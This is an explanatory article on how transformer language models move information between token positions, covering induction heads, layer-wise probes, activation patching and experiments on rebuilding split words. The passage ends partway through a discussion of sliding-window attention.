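# Do language models relay information through neighbouring tokens, and what do layer-wise probes show?

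## How information moves between tokens, and what a layer-wise probe measures

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, given the tokens before it. Most current models are transformers, which keep a separate vector of numbers for each token. An earlier token can help predict what follows a later one only if information passes from the earlier token's vector to the later one's. The information can move directly or through the vectors of tokens in between. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, investigate how much of it moves indirectly. Much of the evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, one for each layer.

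### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, such as common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. The splits can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be a single token after a space but split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. A token's position is its place in the sequence.

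The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains an attention block and a feedforward block, also known as an MLP. The attention block moves information between positions. The feedforward block applies the same function to every position separately, so nothing crosses from one position to another there. Both blocks add their output to what the vector already held. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $m$ for the intermediate value, the update at position $i$ in layer $l$ is

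$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

where $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ stands for the vectors at all positions up to and including $i$, as the previous layer left them. (The formula leaves out the normalisation steps, which rescale each vector on its own.)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so what one layer writes stays available to all later layers until some layer cancels it by writing the opposite. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel between layers and believe that part of its capacity is often reserved for information about tokens other than the one at its own position. Relaying information through neighbouring tokens depends on that capacity. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix and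 converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

### The attention formula

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel and add up their outputs. Head $h$ of layer $l$ contributes the following to position $i$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(X_{\le i}^{l-1}) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\; x_j^{l-1}\, W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$$

$$a_i^{l,h} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i^{l-1} W_Q^{l,h}\,\bigl(X_{\le i}^{l-1} W_K^{l,h}\bigr)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

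The weight $a_{i,j}$ is position $j$'s share of what the head copies to position $i$. To compute it, the head multiplies the vector at $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each candidate position by $W_K$ to get a key. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension $d_k$. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

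The head then copies the value, $x_j W_V$, which $W_O$ writes into the stream at $i$. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head reads, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which prevents any position from reading a later one, so information only moves forward through the text.

### Direct reads and relays

Relaying is possible because heads in layer $l$ read the vectors produced by layer $l-1$. A head in layer 1 reads embeddings, which at position $j$ encode only the token there and, in some models, its position. A head in layer 10 reads vectors to which nine layers have already added, so its keys and values at $j$ also draw on information from tokens before $j$.

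A small case, written out, has both routes in one equation. Take a transformer with two layers, one head in each and no feedforward blocks, and abbreviate $W_V^l W_O^l$ to $W^l$. Substituting the output of layer 1 into layer 2 gives

$$x_i^2 = x_i^0 + \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^1\, x_j^0 W^1 + \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^2\, x_j^0 W^2 + \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{k \le j} a_{i,j}^2\, a_{j,k}^1\; x_k^0 W^1 W^2$$

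The two single sums are direct reads: a head at the destination $i$ takes information straight from the position where it first appeared. The double sum contains the relays. For $k < j < i$, layer 1 copies something from $k$ to $j$, and layer 2 copies it on from $j$ to $i$. The attention weights multiply, so two hops at a weight of one half each deliver a quarter. (Where $j$ equals $k$ or $i$, one of the two heads read its own position and the information still crossed the text in a single hop, which makes it a direct read as well.)

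The sentence "A report about the Impressionists has", from Ferrando and colleagues, illustrates the difference. The model has to choose "has" over "have", although the nearest noun is plural. If each word is one token, the model predicts the verb at "Impressionists", so the information that "report" is singular must reach that position. In a direct read, some head at "Impressionists" attends to "report". In a relay, the position of "about" or "the" receives this information in an early layer, and a head at "Impressionists" reads it from there in a later layer. The feedforward block at the intermediate position may also change the information, which the linear equation above leaves out.

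Relaying information through an intermediate token takes at least two layers, one for each hop, and the causal mask requires every intermediate token to lie between the source and the destination. Over 12 layers, information can reach a position ten tokens later by 352,716 routes, counting only its position after each layer. Twelve of these routes use a single hop. The count doesn't show which routes a model uses, because a route matters only if the trained heads put weight on every hop.

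Elhage and colleagues call two heads that chain in this way a virtual attention head. They often found heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they speculate that chains of previous-token heads make such heads unnecessary. In the two-layer model they analysed, however, removing the contribution of all virtual attention heads barely changed the loss (the model's average prediction error). They held the attention weights fixed, so this ablation measured only the relayed content that ends up in the output. Relayed information can also change where a later head attends, which is how the best-understood relay works.

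### A previous-token head and an induction head

Suppose a model has read A B C A, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token, and has to predict the next one. If the text is repeating itself, the next token is B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head as an attention head that, on repeated random sequences, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises that token's probability.

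In the standard account, this takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and copies A into the stream, so position 2 holds B and a trace of A. The same head does this at every position, so position 3 holds C and a trace of B. In the later layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from its own token, A. This query matches the key at position 2, which includes the copied A, so the head puts most of its weight on position 2. It reads the value B from that position, which raises the probability of B.

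Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that a single ordinary layer cannot do this because B and the second A have no information in common at the start, so a head has no basis for attending from one to the other.

The circuit moves A from position 1 to position 2 so that position 4 can find position 2 and read B, the token the model needs, directly from it. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the relayed information shapes a later head's keys. In V-composition, the relayed content is passed on through the later head's values, as the grammatical number of "report" would be if it went by way of "about". In their two-layer model, the important link was K-composition with a previous-token head. They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of these connections. The corrected diagram keeps that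 link and shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Induction does not strictly require relaying information through an intermediate token. Elhage and colleagues note that a second algorithm is available when the residual stream contains position markers. A head at the final A can fetch the position of the earlier A, and a head in a later layer can then attend to the token after it. Both heads operate at the final A and read directly from the earlier tokens. Completing A B C A correctly therefore doesn't show which algorithm a model uses, and finding out requires examining its internals.

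Muşat and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer to recall which label went with which item. The residual stream included position markers, so the model could in principle have learned either algorithm. The trained weights had the relay form: each position attended to the one before it in layer 1, and what layer 1 fetched determined where layer 2 attended. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that training could move the weights in only 19 directions, and found that three of these make up the induction head. One of the three makes each label attend to the item before it. When they allowed only those three to change, the head emerged slightly sooner than without this restriction.

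Olsson and colleagues tested the relay step by making it unnecessary. As a measure of how much a model gains from context, they took the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer it jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of log-probability) in a short window early in training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed them and never gained much. The group then altered the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the token before:

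$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

with $\alpha$ learned separately for each head and $\sigma(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1. With this change one-layer models did learn from context, and deeper models did so earlier in training than before. The previous-token head, in other words, supplies something specific that a one-layer model lacks, and a hard-wired substitute makes up for the missing layer.

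That is strong evidence for small models. For larger ones, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ablation in which models predicted synthetic token sequences. With all induction heads silenced, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Silencing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect on performance. The experiment removed the heads that do the final reading but left the relay that feeds them intact, so it is only indirect evidence about the first hop.

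*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes another type of attention head, the concept induction head, which attends to the last token of a multi-token word and copies the whole word. This copying can hardly work unless the last token's position already holds some information about the word's earlier tokens.

A map of attention weights would not show the relay in A B C A. At position 4, the map shows a large weight on B and may show none on the first A, although the match depends on that A. Elhage and colleagues use induction heads to warn that anyone who overlooks the link between the two layers would misread the purpose of the previous-token head. Researchers therefore use tools that examine the stream at a chosen position and layer.

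### Layer-wise probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. To build layer-wise probes for the number of the subject in sentences like the one about the report, a researcher collects many sentences, labels each as singular or plural, runs the model on them and saves the residual stream at one chosen position $r$ after every layer. For each layer the researcher then fits a separate classifier,

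$$\hat{y} = g\bigl(x_r^{l}\, W_{\text{probe}} + b_{\text{probe}}\bigr)$$

where $g$ is usually a softmax, and scores it on sentences that played no part in the fitting. The language model's own weights stay as they are. The result is a curve of accuracy against depth. With two equally frequent labels, a probe that has found nothing scores about 50%.

A probe can reach high accuracy through its own capacity to learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends using the simplest adequate probe and a control task, in which the same inputs are given random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

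The read-out position $r$ determines what a curve of probe accuracy across layers measures. If $r$ is the position of "report", the embedding alone gives the answer, so accuracy can be high before any layer has run and the curve can stay flat. If $r$ is the position of "Impressionists", the embedding is the same whether the sentence began with "report" or "reports". As long as the researcher has balanced the sentences so that the second noun is no clue, accuracy starts at chance and can rise only after attention has moved information about the first noun to $r$. If $r$ is the position of the opening "A", the causal mask blocks all information about the first noun, and a probe can only guess from the article itself.

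A rise in probe accuracy at "Impressionists" in layer 6 shows that information about the grammatical number of "report" has arrived there, but not how it arrived. Layer 6 could have read it directly from "report" or from a token in between that had received it earlier. Probing the tokens in between narrows down the route somewhat. If the number becomes decodable at "about" in layer 3 and at "Impressionists" only in layer 6, a relay is possible. If it never becomes decodable in between, a relay looks less likely, though a simple probe may miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

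A trace at "about" also doesn't establish that anything later reads it. In the sequence A B C A, for example, the previous-token head copies B into position 3 just as it copies A into position 2. A probe at position 3 could therefore identify the preceding token with high accuracy, even though the prediction at the end doesn't use that information. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, and each head reads only a small part of it, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of thousands, whereas a probe has access to the whole vector. Barez and colleagues describe "leftover" information from earlier processing, and Ferrando and colleagues likewise treat an accurate probe as evidence of correlation only.

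One way to go further is to delete what the probe found. If $w$ is the probe's direction, subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it,

$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

leaves a vector from which that probe can no longer read the property. If the model's predictions then get worse, the deleted information probably mattered, provided the deletion did not damage something else as well. If they stay the same, the result is harder to read, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

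### Activation patching and attention knockout

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from the same place in another run, and measures how much the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues give an example with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in", where patching a feedforward output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from Italy to France. Patching from an altered text into the original tests whether the model needs the original activation to produce a behaviour, while patching from the original into the altered text tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour.

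Copying a vector from one run into another works best as a test for relays when the two texts differ only in the token whose information may be relayed. For example, one can run the model on A B C A and on X B C A, then replace the layer-1 vector at position 2 in the first run with the one from the second. The token at position 2 is B in both runs, so the two vectors can differ only in the information position 2 received from position 1. If the replacement lowers the probability of B after the final A, the model was using relayed information.

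In attention knockout, researchers set the attention scores for chosen pairs of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights zero, and check what the model can still do. For example, they can block "Impressionists" from attending to "report" in every layer. If the model still prefers "has", the information that "report" is singular probably came through the words between. To test whether the direct route is enough, researchers can instead block the words between from attending to "report".

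Both methods can miss a pathway's role when the model has another way to do the same thing. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention. A model that carries the same fact both by a direct read and by a relay may also lose little when only one of them is blocked. Replacing activations with zeros or random noise can also put the network in states that no real text produces, which is one reason to take the replacement from a run on a similar sentence.

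### Three readings of a local pattern

Suppose that probes find a fact close to its source in the early layers and further along the text in the later ones. One view is that the model has learned to relay information, storing it at intermediate positions because later layers read it from there. Another is that the model gets most of the information it uses by reading directly from the source, and the traces at intermediate positions are by-products that contribute little to the prediction. A third is that the apparent locality is a product of the probing method, which depends on the read-out position and on what a simple classifier can detect, and is therefore weak evidence of how the model moves information.

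## Rebuilding words from fragments as evidence for a learned relay

The most direct experimental support for the view that models learn to relay information comes from very short range, inside single words. A tokenizer often cuts a word into fragments that mean little alone. Llama 2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Because of the causal mask, no position before "astern" can read all four fragments, so the model has to combine them there or later. Researchers call this process detokenization. It is a good test case for relaying because the experimenter knows where the information starts, where it has to arrive and which positions lie in between.

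### Earlier work on detokenization

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) studied the process with layer-wise probes in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Each probe used the residual stream at one position of Llama 2-7B or Llama 3-8B to predict the token at that position or a neighbour, up to three tokens back or one ahead. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, accuracy on the current and preceding tokens drops sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes become much worse at identifying both "Star" and "Wars". Other positions show no comparable drop. The group calls this effect token erasure. They found it in Llama 2-7B on 5,063 factual prompts and about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

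The probes can stop detecting "Star" at the position of "Wars" only after attention has brought information about it there, so this erasure is also evidence that the information arrived. The erasure itself is harder to interpret, because the probes were trained on a random sample of text and may miss a token that the model now stores as part of a whole name.

To find out which strings a model treats as units, the group scored candidate sequences by erasure. For each position in a sequence, they measured how far the probability that the probes assign to the two preceding tokens falls between layer 1 and layer 9. For the last position, they also measured the fall for the token itself. The score is the average of these falls, with those for tokens outside the sequence counted as negative. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2-7B, and 44.9% of them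 were multi-token words or names. It missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles, so erasure is a tendency across many words but a poor way to detect any particular one.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the whole word in the vector at its last fragment. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked at every layer whether the embedding closest to that vector was the full word's. In Llama 2-7B it was for more than 80% of words around layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no embedding of their own, so for these the group inserted the last fragment's vector into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the correct word 64% of the time.

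They also examined how the full word comes to be readable at its last fragment. In layers 1 and 2, the second fragment of a two-token word gives more attention weight to the first fragment than an ordinary word gives to the token before it, but in layers 3 to 17 it gives less. The feedforward blocks then seem to supply the word. When the group removed the feedforward outputs that matched the full word, which came from about 5% of the layers, the share of words they could read at the last fragment fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect.

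Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, analysed the trained weights of GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model on any text. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions, so it adds a trained vector for each place in the sequence to the token's embedding. An attention score in the first layer therefore splits into parts that depend on the two tokens, on their two positions, or on a mixture of both. For the fragment "iens", the token part of one head's score ranks "sap", which completes the word "sapiens", highest among all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The position parts favour nearby tokens. GPT-2's architecture does not build in that preference, so it must come from training.

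Attention weights and embeddings can't establish that a model uses the information it collects. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this causally in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They fed Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models text one character at a time and measured how many of the usual tokens became readable in the residual stream. When they blocked all attention among characters of the same token in the first five layers, fewer tokens became readable in all three models. In related tests, blocking this attention from the early layers onward also lowered the models' scores on multiple-choice questions.

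Blocking attention among all the characters of a token cuts both the direct route from the first character to the last and every route through the characters between them. The test establishes that fragments have to exchange information early, but not whether the information travels directly or through the intermediate characters.

### Pairs of split words

In June 2026 two researchers reported experiments that separate the routes. They took English words that Llama 2-7B's tokenizer keeps as one token, split each into two fragments, and paired splits that shared one fragment. Some pairs shared the last fragment, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", and the rest shared the first. The model rebuilt one word of each pair much better than the other, and the researchers copied activations from the successful run into the failed one to see which activations accounted for the difference.

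They needed a measure of how well the model has rebuilt a word, and defined one that they call canonicity. The model runs once on the split word and once on the same word as a single token. Canonicity is the cosine similarity between the two residual streams at the last position,

$$c = \cos\bigl(x^{30}_{\text{last}}(\text{split}),\; x^{30}_{\text{last}}(\text{whole})\bigr)$$

with layer 30 as the point of comparison in Llama 2-7B. A value of 1 means that the vector at "or" in "po" + "or" points in exactly the direction that the whole token "poor" would have produced. A pair entered the Llama 2-7B dataset only if its two words differed by at least 0.30 on this scale. That left 12,663 pairs.

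When "shown" is split as "sh" + "own", its canonicity is 0.96, and the model's most likely next token is "in", the same as after the whole word. When it is split as "show" + "n", its canonicity is 0.29, and the most likely next token is "ights", as if the "n" had begun the word "nights". Across the dataset, the most likely next token is the same as after the whole word for 78% of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

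So canonicity tracks behaviour, but it is measured against a vector that the model computes. A split word could reach a useful representation that points in another direction and still count as a failure. The measure also requires a single-token form of each word for comparison, so all the splits are artificial.

### Attention and the feedforward block in layer 1

For "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", the local embedding at the last position is the same. Whatever makes one succeed and the other fail has to come from the first fragment. The researchers took the output of the layer 1 attention block at "or" in the successful run and put it in the same place in the failed run. (Work of this kind usually counts layers from 0, which would make layer 1 the second.) They then compared the result with the single-token form of the successful word. Before the patch the average similarity was 0.44, after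 it 0.69, and in the successful run itself 0.91. The share of the gap that the patch closed is

$$\frac{0.69-0.44}{0.91-0.44} \approx 53\%$$

One block in one layer thus carries about half of the difference. Patching in an attention output from an unrelated word at the same place closed 8% of the difference. The model's most likely next token also matched the one it predicted for the whole word more often, rising from 3.5% to 27.6% of cases, compared with 60.4% in the successful runs.

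Layer 1 attention also reads from the preceding token in ordinary text, so the effect might have had nothing to do with words. The researchers checked this with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which have the same structure but contain two whole words. "The cat" has no single-token form, so they measured how far the patch moved the final vector towards that of the source run. The patch closed 6.2% of the distance for two-word sequences and 50.8% for split words.

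In the pairs that share a first fragment, the attention block contributes little to the difference, since its outputs at the last position are nearly identical within a pair (average cosine similarity 0.948). The embedding of the last fragment does differ, and the feedforward block combines it with the signal from attention. Patching the output of the layer 1 feedforward block closed 52% of the gap in these pairs, while patching in an output from an unrelated word closed 12%. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' proposal that attention gathers the fragments and the feedforward block turns them into a word. The paired experiments place the main part of both steps in one layer.

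These results do not show relaying, because a two-fragment word has no position between its fragments. Any information about the first fragment reaches the second by a direct read. The 53% figure is evidence that attention carries a word-specific signal early on, but evidence for a relay has to come from longer words.

### Longer words take more layers

The researchers then split words into as many as six fragments, focusing on pairs of words that differ only in the first fragment, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They replaced the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the replacement closed at least 80% of the gap. From that layer on, the last position holds nearly all the information needed.

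Words of two fragments reach the threshold at layer 2, words of three at layer 5 and words of six at layer 6, so the third fragment adds about three layers and the next three together add about one. Even among words of the same length, the layer depends on how far the differing fragment is from the last position. In 4,609 pairs of three-fragment words that differ only in the middle fragment, the last position reaches the threshold at layer 3. When the first fragment differs, it does so at layer 5.

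Rebuilding a word would take one more layer for each extra fragment if information could advance only one position per layer, and no more layers if the last position read every fragment directly and equally well. The measured growth lies between the two, but direct reading could also produce it if attention heads that reach back three or four tokens are rarer or sit deeper in the network than heads that reach back one. To distinguish a relay from direct reading, the researchers needed to intervene on the middle positions.

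### Corrupting the middle fragments

That intervention, the core of the study, starts from the successful run of a pair and damages it. Suppose "anticipation" is the word in the pair that the model rebuilds well. The researchers replace the residual stream at "ic", after some layer, with the one from the same position and layer in the "participation" run. Both runs have the token "ic" there, so the two vectors can differ only in the information the position has received about "ant" or "part", as with position 2 in the A B C A example.

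The replacement leaves the position of "ant" intact, so the last fragment, "tion", can still read it directly. If the model used only direct reads, the replacement would not lower canonicity at "tion". A drop would therefore mean that "tion" was receiving some information about "ant" through "ic".

Canonicity did fall. In words of five fragments, each middle position matters in a window of two or three layers, and the window moves about one layer deeper with each position to the right. The timing depends on the fragment's place in the word, not on the word's length. The second fragment has its largest effect at layer 2 in words of three fragments and in words of five, and the third has its largest effect one layer later, regardless of length. One would expect this pattern if the signal moved along the word step by step.

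As words get longer, corrupting a single middle position has less effect, while corrupting all of them together has more. Corrupting them all lowers canonicity by up to 9% in words of three fragments and up to 21% in words of five, with the largest drop at layer 2 in both cases. The joint drop is 1.4 times the sum of the individual drops for four fragments and 1.6 times for five. When only one middle position is corrupt, the others make up for part of the loss. The researchers therefore describe the middle positions as parallel relay paths, and use the same idea to explain why each further fragment requires so little extra depth.

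This is strong evidence that relaying occurs. The tokens at the corrupted positions are the same in both runs, the replacement vectors come from real inputs, and swapping them in changes what the last position computes. Finding traces of "ant" at "ic" with a probe could not have shown this effect on the last position.

The evidence for step-by-step movement is less secure. A window that moves one layer deeper per position fits a chain in which "ic" passes the signal to "ipa" and "ipa" passes it to "tion". It also fits an arrangement in which "ic" and "ipa" each read "ant" directly, "ipa" a layer later because it is further away, and "tion" then reads both. Both are relays, but they have different numbers of hops. Path patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends for such questions, would tell them apart because it lets the replaced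 activation affect only one chosen later component. One could let the corrupted "ic" activation reach only "ipa" and see whether "tion" is still affected.

### How much of the signal the relays carry

Taken at face value, a 21% drop means that a five-fragment word keeps 79% of its canonicity when every middle position carries the wrong first fragment. Most of the rebuilding would then not depend on relays. There are reasons to think the 21% figure is too low, and at least one reason to think it could be too high.

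Losing the first fragment entirely would not reduce canonicity to zero, because even the failed split in a two-fragment pair has a similarity of 0.44 to the successful word's whole form. If the two-fragment values of 0.91 and 0.44 are used as end points, a 21% drop covers about two fifths of the available range, and a 9% drop about a sixth. This conversion is rough, since longer words may have different end points, but it shows that the 21% and the 53% for layer 1 attention cannot be compared as shares of the same quantity.

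A second reason is that each experiment corrupts only one layer. The last position keeps whatever it has already read from the middle positions, and in the next layer the middle positions can read the intact first fragment again. Corrupting all the middle positions at layer 2 affects the second fragment at its peak but the third and fourth before theirs. Corrupting them in every early layer would prevent this repair and probably cause a loss of more than 21%.

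Backup can also hide the effect of a corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the effect of a disabled component. The joint drops that exceed the sum of the single drops are a sign of backup among the middle positions. Direct reads may compensate for lost relays in the same way.

However, the corrupted positions carry information about "part" while the direct route carries information about "ant". The last position therefore receives conflicting information, and some of the damage may come from that conflict. Removing the information from the corrupted positions, instead of replacing it, would have tested the relay more cleanly.

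A reverse experiment would help to measure how much the relay contributes. One would run the failed word, leave its first fragment unchanged, replace the middle positions with those from the successful run, and measure how much of the word is recovered. One could also use attention knockout to block the last position from attending to the first, then test how well the middle positions compensate. The current evidence supports a relay that contributes a real but minority share of the signal in words of three to five fragments. Much of the rest most likely comes from direct reads.

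### Twelve models and three kinds of positional encoding

The researchers repeated the two main interventions in twelve models from eight families, with between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters. To find when the attention step happens, they patched the first fragment's residual stream from the successful run into the failed one at successive layers. This patch helps only at layers where the last position has not finished attending to the first fragment. To find when the feedforward step happens, they patched feedforward outputs from failed runs into successful ones to disrupt them. In every model, attention brought in the first fragment over a span of layers, and the feedforward blocks contributed within that span or just after it.

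The depth varied with positional encoding, the way a model represents the order of tokens. Six of the models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the attention score for a pair reflects the distance between them. Five use learned absolute positions, as GPT-2 does. One, BLOOM-7B1, uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to distance. The table gives the first layer at which patching the last position closes at least 80% of the gap.

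| Positional encoding | Models | 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The researchers summarise the contrast as 1 to 5 layers for RoPE models and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions. Replacing the last position's stream at layer 1 already closes between 52% and 83% of the gap in the RoPE models, but only 2.3% in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. The GPT-2 result is hard to reconcile with what Kamoda and colleagues suggest, that the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 may already contain the main mechanism of detokenization. The weights in that layer do favour the right neighbours, but in the larger versions of the model very little of the word has been rebuilt after the first layers.

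Width, depth, parameter count and training data all overlap between the two groups, so none of them explains the split. The tokenizer is a more plausible alternative explanation. All five models with learned positions use the GPT-2 tokenizer, and GPT-J-6B is the only RoPE model that does, so only that model can help separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of positional encoding. It clearly groups with the other RoPE models. For two-fragment words, GPT-J-6B needs 1 layer, while OPT-6.7B, which has the same tokenizer and width and is nearly the same size, needs 10. These two models also differ in training data and type of feedforward block, so a clean test would train two models that differ only in positional encoding. The researchers suspect that a head with access to relative distance can find the previous token in one step, but say they have not tested this.

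The replication shows that attention followed by a feedforward step is common, and that longer words take more layers in all twelve models. The measurements of the relay, including the windows and the 9% and 21% drops, come from Llama 2-7B. It would be interesting to repeat them in BLOOM-7B1 and the models with learned positions, because a fourth fragment can still take up to seven more layers in those models.

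### A probe for successful words

If Llama 2-7B does most of this work by layer 2, the residual stream at that depth should already reveal whether it has succeeded. The researchers tested this with a very simple probe. They ranked split words by canonicity, took the top fifth as successes and the bottom fifth as failures, and averaged the vectors at the last fragment in each group. The probe is the direction from one average to the other,

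$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{success}} - \mu_{\text{failure}} \rVert}$$

and a new word's score is the length of its vector along $\hat d$. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 as chance.

At layer 2 of Llama 2-7B, the probe scored 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words inside Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, it fell to chance. The direction learned from isolated words scored 0.91 on unfamiliar words in sentences. Across the twelve models, each probed at the layer where its two-fragment words reach the 80% mark, scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in context. Leaving out the middle three fifths of the words makes the task easier than it would be in practice, so these scores are better treated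 as a sign that the information is present than as the accuracy of a usable detector.

In the RoPE models, the probe curve peaks within the first 10 to 15% of the layers, and in the models with learned positions it climbs over the first third. Both results agree with the depths found by patching, an independent check that is usually missing, so here the layer-wise probe correctly shows when the model rebuilds the word. It doesn't show the route the information takes, since a direct read and a relay could produce the same curve.

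In the middle layers, the direction learned from isolated words stops working for words in sentences, while a new probe trained on the sentences still does well. The researchers attribute this to context from earlier words accumulating at the same position. A drop in a probe's performance can mean that the position has taken on other information and the old probe no longer fits.

### Words that the tokenizer itself splits

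All of the paired experiments use words that have their own token, so the model has seldom if ever seen "anticipation" in four pieces. Names, technical terms and rare words are always split into pieces, and the researchers leave open whether the same mechanism applies to them. Relays might matter more for these words, because training has given the model practice with exactly those sequences, or less, because the model may have learned a quicker way to recognise them.

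Earlier studies also found token erasure, and extra attention to the first fragment in layers 1 and 2, in words and names that actually consist of several tokens. But Kaplan and colleagues could not recover 22.6% of such words from any layer of Llama 2-7B. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that, in languages with little training data, about a third of candidate words and word parts fail the same kind of test and smaller models do far worse. The candidate lists for the paired experiments were in English.

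Models may also differ in how they combine fragments. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran the two halves of a word separately through six models, added the resulting vectors, and tested whether a fixed linear map could turn the sum into the vector for the whole word. This worked well in most layers of Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, and until the late layers in Falcon and Qwen 2.5. In Llama 3 and 3.1 it worked only moderately at the embedding layer and hardly at all after that. When both halves were run through the model together, however, the match became close in the middle layers. This suggests that Llama models depend more than Gemma 2 on information passed between fragments. The relay measurements come from a Llama model, and a model whose fragments add up more easily might depend less on a relay.

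## Direct reading as the rival account, and how far local reads can carry information

The relays in split words cover only a few tokens, but a question about a long document may depend on a sentence thousands of tokens back. On the rival account, relays contribute little at that distance because each intermediate position mixes the signal with everything else it holds, so little of it remains after many steps. A head that can attend to the whole text can instead read the source in one step.

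An ordinary transformer allows both routes at any distance, which makes the account hard to test there. Models with restricted attention make it easier.

### How far stacked windows can reach

In sliding-window attention, a head can read only the $W$ most recent positions, including its own. Developers use it because full attention requires a lot of compute on long texts. One such layer can move information forward by at most $W-1$ tokens. The next layer reads vectors that may already hold information from $W-1$ tokens further back. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) shows that $L$ layers can therefore move information by up to $L(W-1)$ tokens. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096, the limit is 131,040 tokens. Many papers, including *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), round $L(W-1)$ to $LW$.

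In a model built only from windowed-attention layers, information from beyond the window has to be relayed through intermediate tokens. The nominal reach reflects which paths are available, but doesn't measure how much of the signal gets through.

### Guangxuan Xiao's argument

Guangxuan Xiao of MIT HAN Lab argued in 2025 that very little information travels beyond the window when sliding-window attention layers are stacked. The summary on the lab's site, *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, puts the effective range on the order of the window size $W$, regardless of depth. A blog post, *what i've been reading* (2025), goes through the derivation, and *LT2* (2026), a paper on transformers that run the same layers several times, gives a more formal version.

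The argument replaces the network with a simple averaging process. Each layer keeps a share $\alpha$ of the old vector at a position and fills the remaining $1-\alpha$ with the plain average of the window:

$$h_t^{l} = \alpha\, h_t^{l-1} + \frac{1-\alpha}{W}\sum_{j=0}^{W-1} h_{t-j}^{l-1}$$

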